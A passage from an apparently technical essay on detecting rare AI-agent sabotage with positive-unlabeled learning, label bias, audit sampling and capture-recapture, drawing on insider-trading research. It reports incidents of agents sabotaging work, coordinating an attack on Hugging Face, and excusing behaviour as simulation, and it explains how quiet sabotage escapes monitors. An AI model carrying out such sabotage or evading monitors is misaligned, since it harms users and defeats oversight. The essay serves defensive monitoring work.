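These methods all need π or *c*, and the developer cannot determine either from the data alone. Suppose that half of the 200 acts of sabotage were innocent mistakes that looked exactly like sabotage. The developer would have the same million transcripts and 20 labels, but π would be 0.0001 and *c* would be 0.2. The developer could not tell from the records which situation it was in.

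Zeiberg, Jain and Radivojac (2020), in *Fast Nonparametric Estimation of Class Proportions in the Positive-Unlabeled Classification Setting*, explain that the values of π compatible with the data range from zero to some maximum. If investigators labeled part of a single set, π must be at least the labeled fraction, which is 20 in a million in the example. Researchers usually choose the maximum, which is correct if the innocent records are not themselves a mixture that includes records distributed just like the true cases, a condition called irreducibility. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes assuming irreducibility as preferring the class prior that makes the two groups as different as possible.

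Irreducibility is the weakest of four assumptions that Bekker and Davis list. The strongest is that true cases and innocent records never look alike. The two in between are versions of the requirement that some recognizable group of records consists entirely of true cases. For agents, such a group might be transcripts in which the agent writes that an action breaks its instructions and then takes it anyway.

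An estimator by Garg and colleagues, Best Bin Estimation, relies on finding a group of this kind. The developer first trains a classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled records, then scores records that it kept out of training. For any threshold, it calculates

(share of unlabeled records above the threshold) / (share of confirmed cases above the threshold)

This ratio equals π if only true cases score above the threshold, and is larger if some innocent records do too. The developer therefore looks for the threshold with the lowest ratio, allowing for sampling error because very few records score above the highest thresholds. The method is still used to estimate the class prior, for example in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026).

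In the example, suppose that 10 of the 20 confirmed cases and 100 of the million transcripts score above some threshold. Dividing the share of transcripts above the threshold (0.0001) by the share of confirmed cases above it (0.5) gives 0.0002, which implies 200 true cases. But with only 20 confirmed cases, the true share of cases above the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, so the estimate could range from about 140 to 370 cases, even if every other condition holds.

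Innocent records above the threshold bias the estimate upward. If 25 innocent transcripts score as highly as the 100 true cases, the estimate rises to 250. A higher threshold might exclude them, but no threshold can if even the most suspicious transcripts include innocent runs. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that irreducibility fails if every record has a minimum chance above zero of being negative. This may well be true of sabotage, because investigators often can't rule out an innocent explanation even after reading the agent's reasoning.

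Published tests also involve much more common targets. Garg and colleagues tried their estimator and training method together on several collections in which half of the unlabeled records were positive. Their estimate of the positive share was off by 0.008 on film reviews and 0.026 on one set of images, compared with 0.12 and 0.19 for Elkan and Noto's approach. But an error of 0.008 on a million transcripts would be 8,000 transcripts, 40 times the number of true cases in the example. Errors may well be smaller when cases are rarer, but they would have to be hundreds of times smaller for the estimate to be useful.

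Zeiberg and colleagues use a different method with a similar limitation. Their program repeatedly picks a random confirmed case and removes the unlabeled record most similar to it. The distance between the case and the removed record should rise sharply once the hidden cases run out, and a neural network trained on simulated data identifies that point. The simulations covered class priors from 1 to 99 percent, so a prior of 0.02 percent is well below the network's training range.

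### What the correction buys when cases are rare

A developer that only wants to rank transcripts for review may not need to estimate π. Under SCAR, the correction divides every score by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so a team that can read 50 transcripts a week would read the same 50 with or without it.

When sabotage is rare, hidden cases also make up very little of the unlabeled set. In the example, 180 of the 999,980 unlabeled transcripts are sabotage, or about one in 5,600. Treating every unlabeled transcript as innocent therefore mislabels only a tiny share of the training data.

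This changes when true cases are common in the pool. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident joined the attack. If investigators had confirmed a random 70 of the 700, then 630 of the other 1,130 agents, or 56 percent, would be hidden cases. An ordinary classifier trained to treat all 1,130 as innocent would give even an unmistakable attacker a score of only about 0.1, so it would flag nobody at the usual threshold of 0.5. Dividing the scores by *c* would fix this.

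The correction also helps the developer decide whether an alert is worth investigating. If an investigation costs $300 and would prevent $100,000 of harm per true case, it is worthwhile when the probability of sabotage is above 0.3 percent. With *c* at 0.1, an uncorrected score of 0.001 (0.1 percent) corresponds to a true probability of about 1 percent, so the investigation would prevent about $1,000 of expected harm. A developer that compared uncorrected scores with the 0.3 percent threshold would stop reading its list of alerts too early.

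The argument about ranking assumes a classifier that has learned the exact probability of a label, but a real classifier has to learn from limited data. Among transcripts that look like sabotage, hidden cases outnumber labeled ones by nine to one, however rare sabotage is overall. A flexible classifier may memorize which of these near-identical transcripts have labels, instead of giving all of them a score of about 0.1. It would then rank new transcripts less accurately.

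Experiments suggest that this can be a serious problem. In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) compared PU methods on 14 collections in which about 1 to 14 percent of records were positive. They hid some of the positive labels at random, as SCAR requires, and tested the rankings on records held out of training. Most of the methods in the table below use XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as an analyst works down the ranked list. Random guessing would score about 0.06.

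| Method | 25% of positives labeled | 75% of positives labeled |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unlabeled treated as innocent | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost with the unbiased formula | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost with the non-negative formula | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost with their new formula | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| A random forest adapted to PU data | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| XGBoost with all the true labels | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With a quarter of the positives labeled, the best PU methods recovered about 70 percent of what the shortcut had lost. The new formula modifies the non-negative one to give more weight to records that are hard for the classifier. The extra weight matters for rare targets because minimizing total errors favors a detector that flags nothing over one that catches most of the sabotage. In the example, the first makes 200 errors and the second makes 880.

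Zavitsanos and Paliouras deliberately left most settings at their defaults. This may have hurt the shortcut's results, since more cautious settings would have made XGBoost less able to memorize individual labels. Their rarest target, at 1 percent, was also 50 times more common than sabotage in the example. However, some of their training sets had even fewer labels than the example, with only about three labeled positives in the smallest case.

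The gain was much smaller in their test on real financial reports. They used 47,086 annual records of US companies, about 1 percent of which contained misstatements. To imitate what an auditor would have known at the time, they removed the label from any misstatement that came to light only later, which hid about 40 percent of the positives in the training data. They then measured precision among each model's top-ranked reports, counting as many reports as there were real misstatements. A neural network that treated unlabeled reports as correct had a precision of 17.6 percent. A similar network with the PU formula reached 19.1 percent, and XGBoost with the same formula reached 19.95 percent.

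An auditor reading the top 100 reports would therefore find about two more misstatements with a PU method, which is worthwhile because it requires no extra labels. But the two results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on how many cases are hidden and how easily the ordinary classifier memorizes labels. If a developer has a few confirmed cases and an unknown number of hidden ones, it makes sense to train both kinds of detector and compare them.

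The type of model can matter even more than the PU formula. In the same 14 collections, neural networks trained with the unbiased and non-negative formulas scored about 0.12, well below the XGBoost shortcut. This result may not hold for long transcripts, because the collections were small tables of at most 5,000 records, on which tree-based models like XGBoost tend to do well.

### Comparing methods without confirmed negatives

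*Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 PU methods on four datasets, two of photographs and two of letters and digits. No method was best in every case, and some of the early, simple ones did nearly as well as the best.

Part of the apparent progress in earlier studies came from unfair comparisons. The unbiased and non-negative formulas assume that the unlabeled records are a random sample of all records, but researchers often tested them on a single set after removing the labeled cases, which left too few positives among the unlabeled records. If half of all records are positive and half of those have labels, only a third of the unlabeled records are positive. Wang and colleagues put the labeled cases back when calculating the unlabeled term. In one test on photographs, this raised the accuracy of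 the unbiased formula from 80.2 to 85.9 percent and that of the non-negative formula from 82.0 to 85.5 percent. In the example with a million transcripts, putting back the 20 labeled cases would make little difference.

Many earlier studies had also chosen their settings by checking them against true labels, including confirmed negatives, which a real user of PU learning would not have. When Wang and colleagues chose settings that way, one method was 82 percent accurate. When they chose them using only positives and unlabeled records, its accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Most methods lost far less accuracy, often only a point or two.

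Their main substitute for true accuracy is

proxy accuracy = 2π · (share of held-out confirmed cases flagged) + (share of all records not flagged)

On average, the proxy accuracy equals the true accuracy plus π. Since π is the same for every detector, the detector with the highest proxy accuracy should also have the highest true accuracy. The second measure treats the unlabeled records as innocent and calculates how often a confirmed case scores higher than an unlabeled one. It doesn't require an estimate of π, but it evaluates only how a detector ranks records. One method chosen this way ranked a random positive above a random negative about 93 percent of the time, yet classified every record as positive at its default threshold.

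A newer kind of method leaves few settings to choose. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trained a small neural network on a vast number of artificial PU problems. Given the positives and unlabeled records of a new problem, the network scores the unlabeled records without further training. On 20 test problems, it ranked a random positive above a random negative 88 percent of the time on average, compared with 84 percent for the best of four older methods. But about half of the unlabeled records in these tests were positive, and the tests typically had about 200 labeled cases. Liu and colleagues do not guarantee the network's performance when one class is extremely rare.

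Proxy accuracy is as poor a measure of a detector as true accuracy when targets are rare. Bekker and Davis describe a better measure, the squared recall divided by the share of all records that the detector flags. It is high only when both precision and recall are high, and under SCAR the developer can estimate it from confirmed cases and unlabeled records without knowing π.

The detector that flags 1,000 transcripts and catches 16 of the 20 confirmed cases scores 0.8² / 0.001, or 640. A stricter one that flags 400 and catches 10 scores 0.5² / 0.0004, or 625, so the first is slightly better. If the first had caught 15 cases instead of 16, it would have scored about 560, below the stricter one. When the review budget is fixed, every detector flags the same number of transcripts, so the best one is whichever catches the most held-out confirmed cases, though with only 20 such cases, a single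 one can still decide the result.

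## What goes wrong when the confirmed cases are few and untypical?

Most PU methods assume that investigators are equally likely to label every true case (SCAR), but people who investigate fraud or sabotage usually label the cases that are easiest to find. A detector trained on those cases will mostly find more of the same kind.

### Why caught cases are untypical

Clumsy acts are easier to catch than careful ones. Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, note that patients with a severe form of a disease are more likely to have a diagnosis in their medical records than patients with a mild one. The later journal version, published under the same title, makes a similar point about fraud, where the labeled cases are those an investigation has confirmed and many others go undetected. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face nearly confessed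 by writing that the user had not authorized the attack. An agent that did the same harm without mentioning its instructions would have been much harder to label.

Investigators also tend to look where they have found something before. Anthropic's largest scan, for example, selected transcripts with signs of internet access, because the known incidents had involved it. If a developer trains a detector on the results of such a scan, it will flag similar transcripts for review, and the cases reviewers confirm will make the next training set even more one-sided.

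Finally, only provable cases become labels. If Tyler Loudon had kept quiet, his purchase might still be unlabeled. The SEC has also dropped referrals because the profits were small, so small trades are probably labeled less often, even when investigators notice them. With agents, the best proof of knowledge is often the agent's own written reasoning, so agents that write down their intentions will be overrepresented among the labeled cases.

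### What biased labels do to a detector

Suppose again that a million transcripts contain 200 acts of sabotage and that investigators have confirmed 20 of them. This time, 100 of the acts are conspicuous and 100 are quiet. Investigators have confirmed 19 of the conspicuous acts but only 1 of the quiet ones, so the average label frequency is still 0.10.

| | Conspicuous | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
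| Confirmed | 19 | 1 |
| Hidden | 81 | 99 |
| Raw score of a transcript that is 40% likely to be sabotage | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| The same score divided by 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The raw score is the probability that a transcript has a label. For the quiet transcript, this is 0.40 × 0.01, or 0.004. Dividing by the average label frequency gives a corrected score of 0.04, a tenth of the true probability. The conspicuous transcript gets a corrected score nearly twice its true probability. Even a quiet transcript that was certainly sabotage would get a corrected score of only 0.10.

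Under SCAR, a developer that only wanted a ranking could ignore the correction, but biased labels distort the ranking too. The quiet transcript, with a 40 percent chance of being sabotage, ranks below a conspicuous one with a 3 percent chance and a raw score of 0.0057. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week from the top of the list might never reach the quiet one.

Testing the detector on held-out confirmed cases will not reveal the problem, because those cases have the same bias. For example, if half of all sabotage is conspicuous, a detector that catches 90 percent of conspicuous acts and 10 percent of quiet ones has a recall of 50 percent. If 95 percent of the confirmed cases are conspicuous, its expected recall on them is 86 percent.

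Estimates of how many cases are hidden also go wrong. Suppose a classifier could separate both kinds of sabotage perfectly from innocent work. It would find 81 hidden conspicuous cases. Since 95 percent of the confirmed cases are conspicuous, an estimator that relies on SCAR would treat these 81 as 95 percent of all hidden cases and estimate the total at about 85, when it is 180.

### Modeling the chance of being labeled

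The obvious repair is to divide each score by the label frequency for that kind of record instead of by the average. Researchers call this frequency the propensity score, written *e*(*x*), and

p(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *e*(*x*) · p(*y* = 1 | *x*)

Dividing the quiet transcript's score of 0.004 by its own label frequency of 0.01 gives the correct probability of sabotage, 0.40. But the developer knows only the score, which is the product of the probability and the label frequency. The same score could come from a 0.04 probability of sabotage and a 0.10 probability that investigators would have caught it. Choosing between these explanations requires a further assumption about how labeling works.

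Most methods of this kind alternate many times between fitting a model of the true class and fitting a model of the propensity score, according to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024). The methods assume that labeling depends only on features in the data. If it depends on anything else, such as whether an employee happened to be watching, Teisseyre and colleagues consider the problem unsolvable until someone records that information. A developer could help by recording how each confirmed case was found and which transcripts people have reviewed.

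The extra flexibility also slows training and can reduce accuracy when SCAR does hold. In a comparison on seven datasets with a constant label frequency of 0.5, a method that modeled labeling took three to 14 times as long to train as a simple SCAR method. It was less accurate on four of the datasets and more accurate on two. The largest gap was on a set of photographs, where it was 72 percent accurate and the simple method 81 percent.

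### Testing whether SCAR holds

Teisseyre and colleagues therefore developed a test to help users choose between the two kinds of method. If SCAR holds, the labeled cases should look like a random draw from all true cases. Nobody has a list of all true cases, so the test approximates one. It trains an ordinary classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled records, then adds the highest-scoring unlabeled records to the labeled ones until the set is as large as the class prior implies. In the example, this set would contain the 20 confirmed cases and the 180 highest-scoring unlabeled transcripts.

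The program then labels records in this set at random, each with a 10 percent chance, and measures how much the labeled records differ from the whole set. It does this 300 times. The test rejects SCAR if the records with real labels differ from the whole set more than the randomly labeled records did in at least 95 percent of the runs.

Teisseyre and colleagues recommend the version of the test that compares the distribution of each feature separately. It kept false alarms to about the intended 5 percent on all seven datasets. When they made labeling depend moderately on one feature, the test detected this in 24 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the dataset. With a stronger dependence, the range was 57 to 100 percent. On artificial data, the test detected a strong dependence almost every time once there were about 500 records. Roughly half of those were positive, so there were more than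 a hundred labeled cases.

A developer with 20 confirmed cases would have much less chance of detecting a bias. It would also need to know the class prior, and setting this too high often makes the test wrongly reject SCAR. The classifier that selects the substitute set is trained on the biased labels, so it gives quiet cases low scores and few of them may enter the set. The test would then mostly compare conspicuous cases with each other and might find no difference. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a developer's labels are typical.

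### Grouping the cases by type

Kumar and Lambert's method, PULSNAR, divides the confirmed cases into types and assumes that within each type, every case is equally likely to have a label, so it does not need a model of how investigators work. It first trains a classifier on all the labeled and unlabeled records to find which features matter most, then uses those features to sort the labeled cases into groups. For each group, it trains a new classifier to distinguish that group from all the unlabeled records and estimates how many hidden cases of that type there are. It then adds up the estimates.

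In the example, PULSNAR would ideally estimate 81 hidden conspicuous cases and 99 hidden quiet ones, for the correct total of 180. In practice, it would have to learn what quiet sabotage looks like from a single transcript. It would also miss any type of sabotage that investigators had never confirmed, because it needs labeled examples of every type.

Kumar and Lambert had far more labels in their main experiment, which used artificial data with 2,000 labeled positives, 400 from each of five types, and 6,000 unlabeled records. The rarest type made up one in 31 of the hidden positives and the most common 16 in 31, so the labeled positives had a very different mix from the hidden ones. They varied the share of positives among the unlabeled records from 1 to 50 percent. PULSNAR's estimates of that share were accurate at every level, while each of the five methods that rely on SCAR estimated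 too high or too low at some or all levels. They found the same on six real datasets. They also used PULSNAR to estimate how often self-harm was missing from health records, and report that a review of patients' charts confirmed the estimate.

PULSNAR has weaknesses even with enough labels. It always divides the confirmed cases into at least two groups. If there is only one type, the groups will be nearly identical, and PULSNAR may count the same hidden cases twice. The user therefore has to know beforehand whether SCAR holds. Kumar and Lambert could not guarantee that the estimate is an upper limit on the number of hidden cases. The probabilities PULSNAR assigned to individual unlabeled records were also inaccurate when 1 percent of those records were positive, and sabotage in the example is 50 times rarer.

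### What ten or twenty positives do to a classifier

With very few positives, coincidences look like patterns. Suppose a program describes each transcript with 10,000 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with sabotage, and each feature is present in a random half of all transcripts. The chance that ten confirmed cases all share a given feature is 1 in 1,024, so about ten of the features will be present in every confirmed case. A rule that requires all of them would flag every confirmed case and only about one in 1,000 other transcripts. It would look like an excellent detector, but it would catch only about one in 1,000 new acts of sabotage.

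With 20 independent cases, there is only about a 1 percent chance that even one irrelevant feature is present in all of them. But confirmed cases are often not independent. Suppose the 20 come from two incidents, and all the transcripts from an incident share the same incidental features, such as task, model and software. Then about a quarter of the irrelevant features, or 2,500, will be present in all 20 cases.

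Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If *n* cases come in groups of *m*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent cases. The correlation ρ is 0 if cases from the same group are no more alike than cases from different groups, and 1 if they are identical. With ρ at 0.5, 20 cases from two incidents are worth fewer than four independent ones, and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are worth two. Even with ρ at 0.1, the 700 are worth only about ten. Nobody can measure ρ from a single incident, because there is no other incident to compare it with.

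Related cases also make tests misleading. If a developer randomly splits the transcripts from one incident between the training and test sets, the classifier can do well by recognizing the incident rather than sabotage. The developer should instead hold out whole incidents, although two incidents allow only two such tests.

Even a fair test gives only a rough estimate of recall when there are few cases. A detector that catches 16 of 20 independent cases could plausibly have a true recall from 56 to 94 percent. If it catches 8 of 10, the range is 44 to 97 percent.

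### Classifiers trained on prosecuted trades

Researchers who study insider trading have more labels than this, but they have had similar problems. For *A Random Forest approach to detect and identify Unlawful Insider Trading*, Neupane and Griva (2024) downloaded 9.6 million reports that US company insiders filed about their own trades between 2003 and 2022. They matched the names on these reports to defendants in SEC complaints, which gave them 1,992 trades to label as unlawful. They added 1,992 randomly chosen trades as lawful examples, so half of the trades in their data were labeled unlawful.

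The paper's best random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, was 99.1 percent accurate, although the abstract gives the best result as 96.4 percent. The model missed 1 percent of the unlawful trades and flagged 0.7 percent of the lawful ones. An earlier study by Deng and colleagues, which used 320 trades, reached about 78 percent accuracy.

The balanced data makes the new result look far more useful than it is. Applied to all 9.6 million reports, the model would flag nearly all of the 1,992 known cases and about 67,000 other trades. Only about 3 percent of its alerts would be known cases, though some of the others might be undiscovered ones. Neupane and Griva acknowledge that many unlawful trades go unnoticed and that a balanced dataset is not very realistic.

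The labels are also doubtful. A matching name shows that a person has been in trouble with the SEC, but not which of their trades broke the law. About 84 percent of the trades labeled unlawful were acquisitions, and Neupane and Griva attribute the many acquisitions in their data to executives' pay, such as stock awarded for meeting targets. Receiving such an award is not normally insider trading, so many of the labels may be wrong.

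The model may therefore have learned to recognize people and companies. Neupane and Griva split the trades at random, so trades by one defendant could appear in both the training and test data, with the same job title and similar company finances. In one of their analyses, the most important features included whether the person was an officer or owned more than 10 percent of the company. Accuracy also rose from 90.5 to 99.1 percent when they used all 3,984 trades instead of 320. More data usually helps, but it would also have given the model more trades by the same defendants to recognize. Testing the model on defendants absent from the training data would show how much of its accuracy came from recognizing people and companies.

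The reports also exclude many offenders. Loudon was not an insider at TravelCenters, so he had no reason to file one, and an executive who tips off a friend does not report the friend's trades. A model trained on these reports learns from people who traded under their own names and disclosed the trades.

In a follow-up study, *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading* (2025), Neupane, Griva and colleagues tried to identify what makes a trade likely to be unlawful. They found significant relationships with several features, including whether the trader was a director. This could mean that directors break the law more often, but the SEC may also find it easier to prove that a director had inside information. Data made up of the SEC's cases cannot distinguish between these explanations.

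*Detecting Insider Trading in the Era of Big Data and Machine Learning* takes typical features of insider trading from regulators' cases and searches account-level trading data for people who match them. The suspicious insiders it identified earned significantly higher returns than a random sample. Those higher returns are useful evidence that doesn't depend on the labels, provided that high profits were not among the features used to select the insiders. The search would still miss insiders who behave differently from those regulators have caught.

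### Searching for unusual behavior

Anomaly detection avoids biased labels because it doesn't use labels. For *A machine learning approach to support decision in insider trading detection*, Mazzarisi, Ravagnani and colleagues (2024) worked with Italy's market regulator, Consob, on data covering about 2.25 million anonymous investors and 286 stocks. They had no labels, partly because of strict privacy rules.

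The method looks for investors who suddenly change their behavior before a takeover bid. For each investor and each month, it calculates three numbers: the investor's net purchases or sales of the stock, that stock's share of the investor's total trading, and the largest position the investor held. It scales the amounts to the investor's own history, so a small investor can look as suspicious as a large one. A clustering program then groups investors with similar numbers. The suspicious group contains people who bought heavily, traded little else and reached their largest position just before the announcement. Anyone in that group who had never been in it before counts as a suspect.

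The researchers describe one bid in detail, for the machinery maker IMA in July 2020. Of the 26,911 investors who had traded the stock, 379 were in the suspicious group in the last month, and 303 of those were new to it. Newcomers made up a larger share of this group than of the others, as insider trading would produce, although rumors of a bid could have the same effect. The method gave 224 of the 303 the highest possible score, and the researchers ranked these by the number of shares they had bought. This ranking favors finding large trades over small ones like those of Casero Sanchez.

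Mazzarisi and colleagues also tried a second method, which looks for groups of investors who trade on the same days. It found 1,662 suspicious investors in the IMA case, but 1,635 of them belonged to one large group, probably because the same firm managed their portfolios. Under a less strict statistical threshold, the groups merged and the number of suspects fell to zero. The two methods had only four suspects in common. Mazzarisi and colleagues consider this small overlap a strength because the methods look for different things. The overlap would also be small if most of the suspects were innocent, and without labels nobody can tell which explanation is right.

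In a companion paper, *Dimensionality reduction techniques to support insider trading detection*, Ravagnani, Lillo and colleagues (2024) let a program learn typical patterns from each investor's full series of daily positions. It flags investors whose positions shortly before a bid fit those patterns poorly. Mazzarisi and colleagues report that the results agreed well with those of the clustering method. But both methods look for sudden buying before an announcement, so they would also agree in flagging an innocent investor who happened to buy then. Both papers describe a proof of concept that Consob does not use in its investigations.

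The main weakness of anomaly detection is that unusual behavior is often innocent and harmful behavior can look ordinary. Mazzarisi and colleagues note that offenders may disguise what they do and that normal behavior changes over time. AI agents' normal behavior may change with every new model, and adding one bad line to a scoring script differs little from an agent's ordinary work.

### Written rules and artificial cases

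Developers can write a detection rule from one confirmed case, or none. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer could write a rule that flags any agent that leaves messages for other agents where it shouldn't. Reviewers can see why such a rule flagged a transcript. Mazzarisi and colleagues chose simple methods for the same reason, since a regulator may have to explain its suspicions in court. But rules catch only the behavior that the people writing them thought of. Rules based on confirmed cases will have the same bias as the labels, and a capable agent may be able to work out what the rules are.

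Artificial positives can in principle correct this bias, because developers can deliberately create the quiet cases that investigators seldom catch. The simplest technique, oversampling, creates new positives by copying or blending the existing ones. It adds no new kinds of sabotage, so oversampling 19 conspicuous cases and one quiet one would produce mostly more conspicuous cases. The journal version of the PULSNAR paper also describes oversampling as poorly suited to PU data because the unlabeled records contain hidden positives. The new positives would resemble hidden cases that the training program still treats as innocent.

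Staging new cases, or training models to sabotage, adds variety. But these cases reflect what their creators imagine, and a classifier may learn to recognize artificial transcripts instead of sabotage. Developers can reduce this risk by producing innocent transcripts in the same way, with the same tasks and tools, so that being artificial no longer predicts the label. They still need to check whether the detector works on real sabotage, because it may miss far more real cases than artificial ones, as Anthropic's auto-mode classifier did.

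A developer with only a few confirmed cases might do better to train a detector on artificial cases and save the real ones for testing. Twenty real cases are too few to train a detector to recognize sabotage, but they are enough to show that a detector doesn't work if it misses 15 of them.

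## How can anyone estimate what was never caught?

Suppose a developer keeps ten confirmed cases out of training, and its detector catches nine of them. Its estimated recall is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 99.7 percent. A detector with a recall of only 56 percent would still catch at least nine of the ten in about one test in 40. If the detector has found 90 true cases in a year, it may therefore have missed anywhere from almost none to about 70.

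With 100 test cases and 90 catches, the interval would narrow to between 82 and 95 percent. But these intervals account only for chance in the selection of test cases. Confirmed cases are mostly conspicuous, so the true recall could be well below 56 percent. Estimates of the class prior have the same weakness. A better estimate requires new evidence about the records the detector did not flag.

### Auditing unflagged records

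The most direct method is to review a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 out of 10 million and find no sabotage. If a share *p* of the transcripts contained sabotage, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. More generally, if *n* random records contain no cases, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

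A rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 3,000 missed cases among the 10 million transcripts. If the detector had caught nine true cases in the same week, its recall could be anywhere from 0.3 to 100 percent. Reviewers would have to read about three million transcripts without finding a case to show that it had missed fewer than ten. At ten minutes each, this would take one person working full time about 250 years.

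Random audits are much more informative about common behavior. If agents evade restrictions in 1 percent of their runs, 10,000 reviews will find about 100 examples and narrow the estimated rate to between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 percent.

### Reading more where cases are likely

Reviewers can get more from the same effort by concentrating on transcripts that scored just below the alert threshold. To avoid biasing the estimate, they weight each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection. A case found in a transcript that had a 1 in 4 chance of selection counts as four cases, and one found in a transcript that had a 1 in 2,000 chance counts as 2,000.

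Suppose the detector has missed 100 cases among the 10 million unflagged transcripts, and reviewers can read 10,000. The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) of their estimate.

| How reviewers choose the 10,000 | All 100 missed cases are among the 20,000 highest scores | 80 are among the 20,000 highest scores, 20 are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 10 million | 316 | 316 |
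| 5,000 from the 20,000 highest scores, 5,000 from the rest | 17 | 200 |

If all the missed cases have high scores, reviewers will find about 25 of them, and the estimate will usually be close to 100. About nine times in ten, a random audit of the same size would find no missed cases. The rest of the time, it would give an estimate of 1,000 or more.

The gain is much smaller if 20 quiet cases have low scores. Reviewers will nearly always miss all 20 and estimate the total at about 80. In roughly one audit in 100, they will read one of the 20, which adds about 2,000 to the estimate. A developer that expected this could reduce the error by assigning about 92 percent of its reviews to low-scoring transcripts, but the typical error would still be about 150.

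The developer can use a detector, even a poor one, to divide the transcripts into groups to sample from. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this kind of sampling to measure how many rule-breaking comments online platforms miss under EU law. It explains that an inaccurate classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a human decides whether each sampled comment breaks the rules.

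The method has been tested on more common targets than sabotage. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation based on notes from a central bank's interviews with companies, in which most paragraphs do not concern wages. The true recall was 0.95, and sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups, instead of sampling at random, cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

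*Low-Shot Validation* (2021) describes a more general version in which every record can have its own chance of selection, as long as that chance is never zero. A developer who reviewed only transcripts near the threshold would learn nothing about the others. The best selection chances depend on how likely each record is to be a case, which neural networks often estimate badly for rare categories.

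### When reviewers make mistakes

These calculations assume that reviewers judge every transcript correctly. If they recognize only 80 percent of the sabotage they read, finding none in an audit of 10,000 transcripts allows for up to 3,750 missed cases instead of 3,000. If they did as badly as Anthropic's paid testers, who refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, the limit would be about 22,000.

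False accusations can distort the estimate even more. If *p* is the true rate of sabotage, *r* the reviewers' recall and *f* their false-positive rate, the share of transcripts that they label as sabotage is

*a* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers label 15 of 10,000 transcripts as sabotage, with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. About ten of the 15 labels are then false, and the true rate is about 6.3 in 10,000. Correcting for the reviewers' errors reduces the estimate for all 10 million transcripts from 15,000 missed cases to about 6,300. But if the false-positive rate were 1.5 in 1,000, the corrected estimate would be zero. To tell these two rates apart, a developer would have to test the reviewers on more than 10,000 transcripts known to contain no sabotage, and no developer is likely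 to have that many.

Having other investigators examine the 15 labeled transcripts thoroughly takes less work. This removes most of the false labels but can't find sabotage that the first reviewers missed. To measure how much those reviewers miss, a developer can slip known cases of sabotage into their queue. If these cases are artificial and easier to recognize than real ones, the developer will overestimate the reviewers' recall.

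The same problem affects estimates that rely on automated graders. To estimate how often Mythos 5 used simulation as an excuse during training, Anthropic graded samples of episodes from several families of tasks, then weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. For certain computer and website tasks, the rate late in training was about 0.14 percent. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 innocent episodes, about 70 percent of the flagged episodes at such a rate would be errors.

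### Comparing two searches

A developer can also search for the same cases in two independent ways and compare the results. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose an automated monitor finds 12 acts of sabotage, employees report 8, and 4 are on both lists. The employees reported 4 of the monitor's 12 cases, so their recall is about one third. If their 8 reports are a third of all cases, then

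total = (12 × 8) / 4 = 24

The two lists together contain 16 different cases, so about eight remain hidden. This estimate is very rough because the lists overlap so little, and totals from 16 to 70 are compatible with these numbers at the 95 percent confidence level.

The two searches are also rarely independent, which is a larger problem. Suppose again that there are 100 conspicuous and 100 quiet acts of sabotage, and that each search finds 90 percent of the conspicuous acts but only 10 percent of the quiet ones. Each then finds 100 cases, and 82 are on both lists (81 conspicuous and one quiet). The formula gives a total of 122, which suggests that only four cases remain hidden, when the true number is 82.

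Calculating the total separately for each type would fix this, since (90 × 90) / 81 and (10 × 10) / 1 both equal 100. But the estimate for the quiet acts depends on a single shared case. With two shared cases it would fall to 50, and with none the formula would give no answer.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If employees stop reporting cases they know the monitor has flagged, their list in the first example might shrink from eight to six and the overlap from four to two. The estimated total would then rise from 24 to (12 × 6) / 2, or 36. A third search helps reveal when two searches overlap too much or too little, but it does not help if all three miss the same quiet cases.

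The formula can mislead a developer when the searches are not independent, as with Anthropic's scans. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its later scan of 481 million transcripts found the same three and one more. The formula gives a total of (3 × 4) / 3, or four, which would leave none hidden. But Anthropic already knew about all four incidents, and both searches looked for agents with internet access. OpenAI's report that its monitor caught everything employees had noticed is similarly weak evidence of perfect recall, because employees are most likely to notice conspicuous behavior, which a monitor is also likely to catch.

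### How much financial crime goes undetected?

Economists have tried to estimate hidden financial crime without auditing a random sample of companies or trades. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US accounting firms. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny from investors and journalists.

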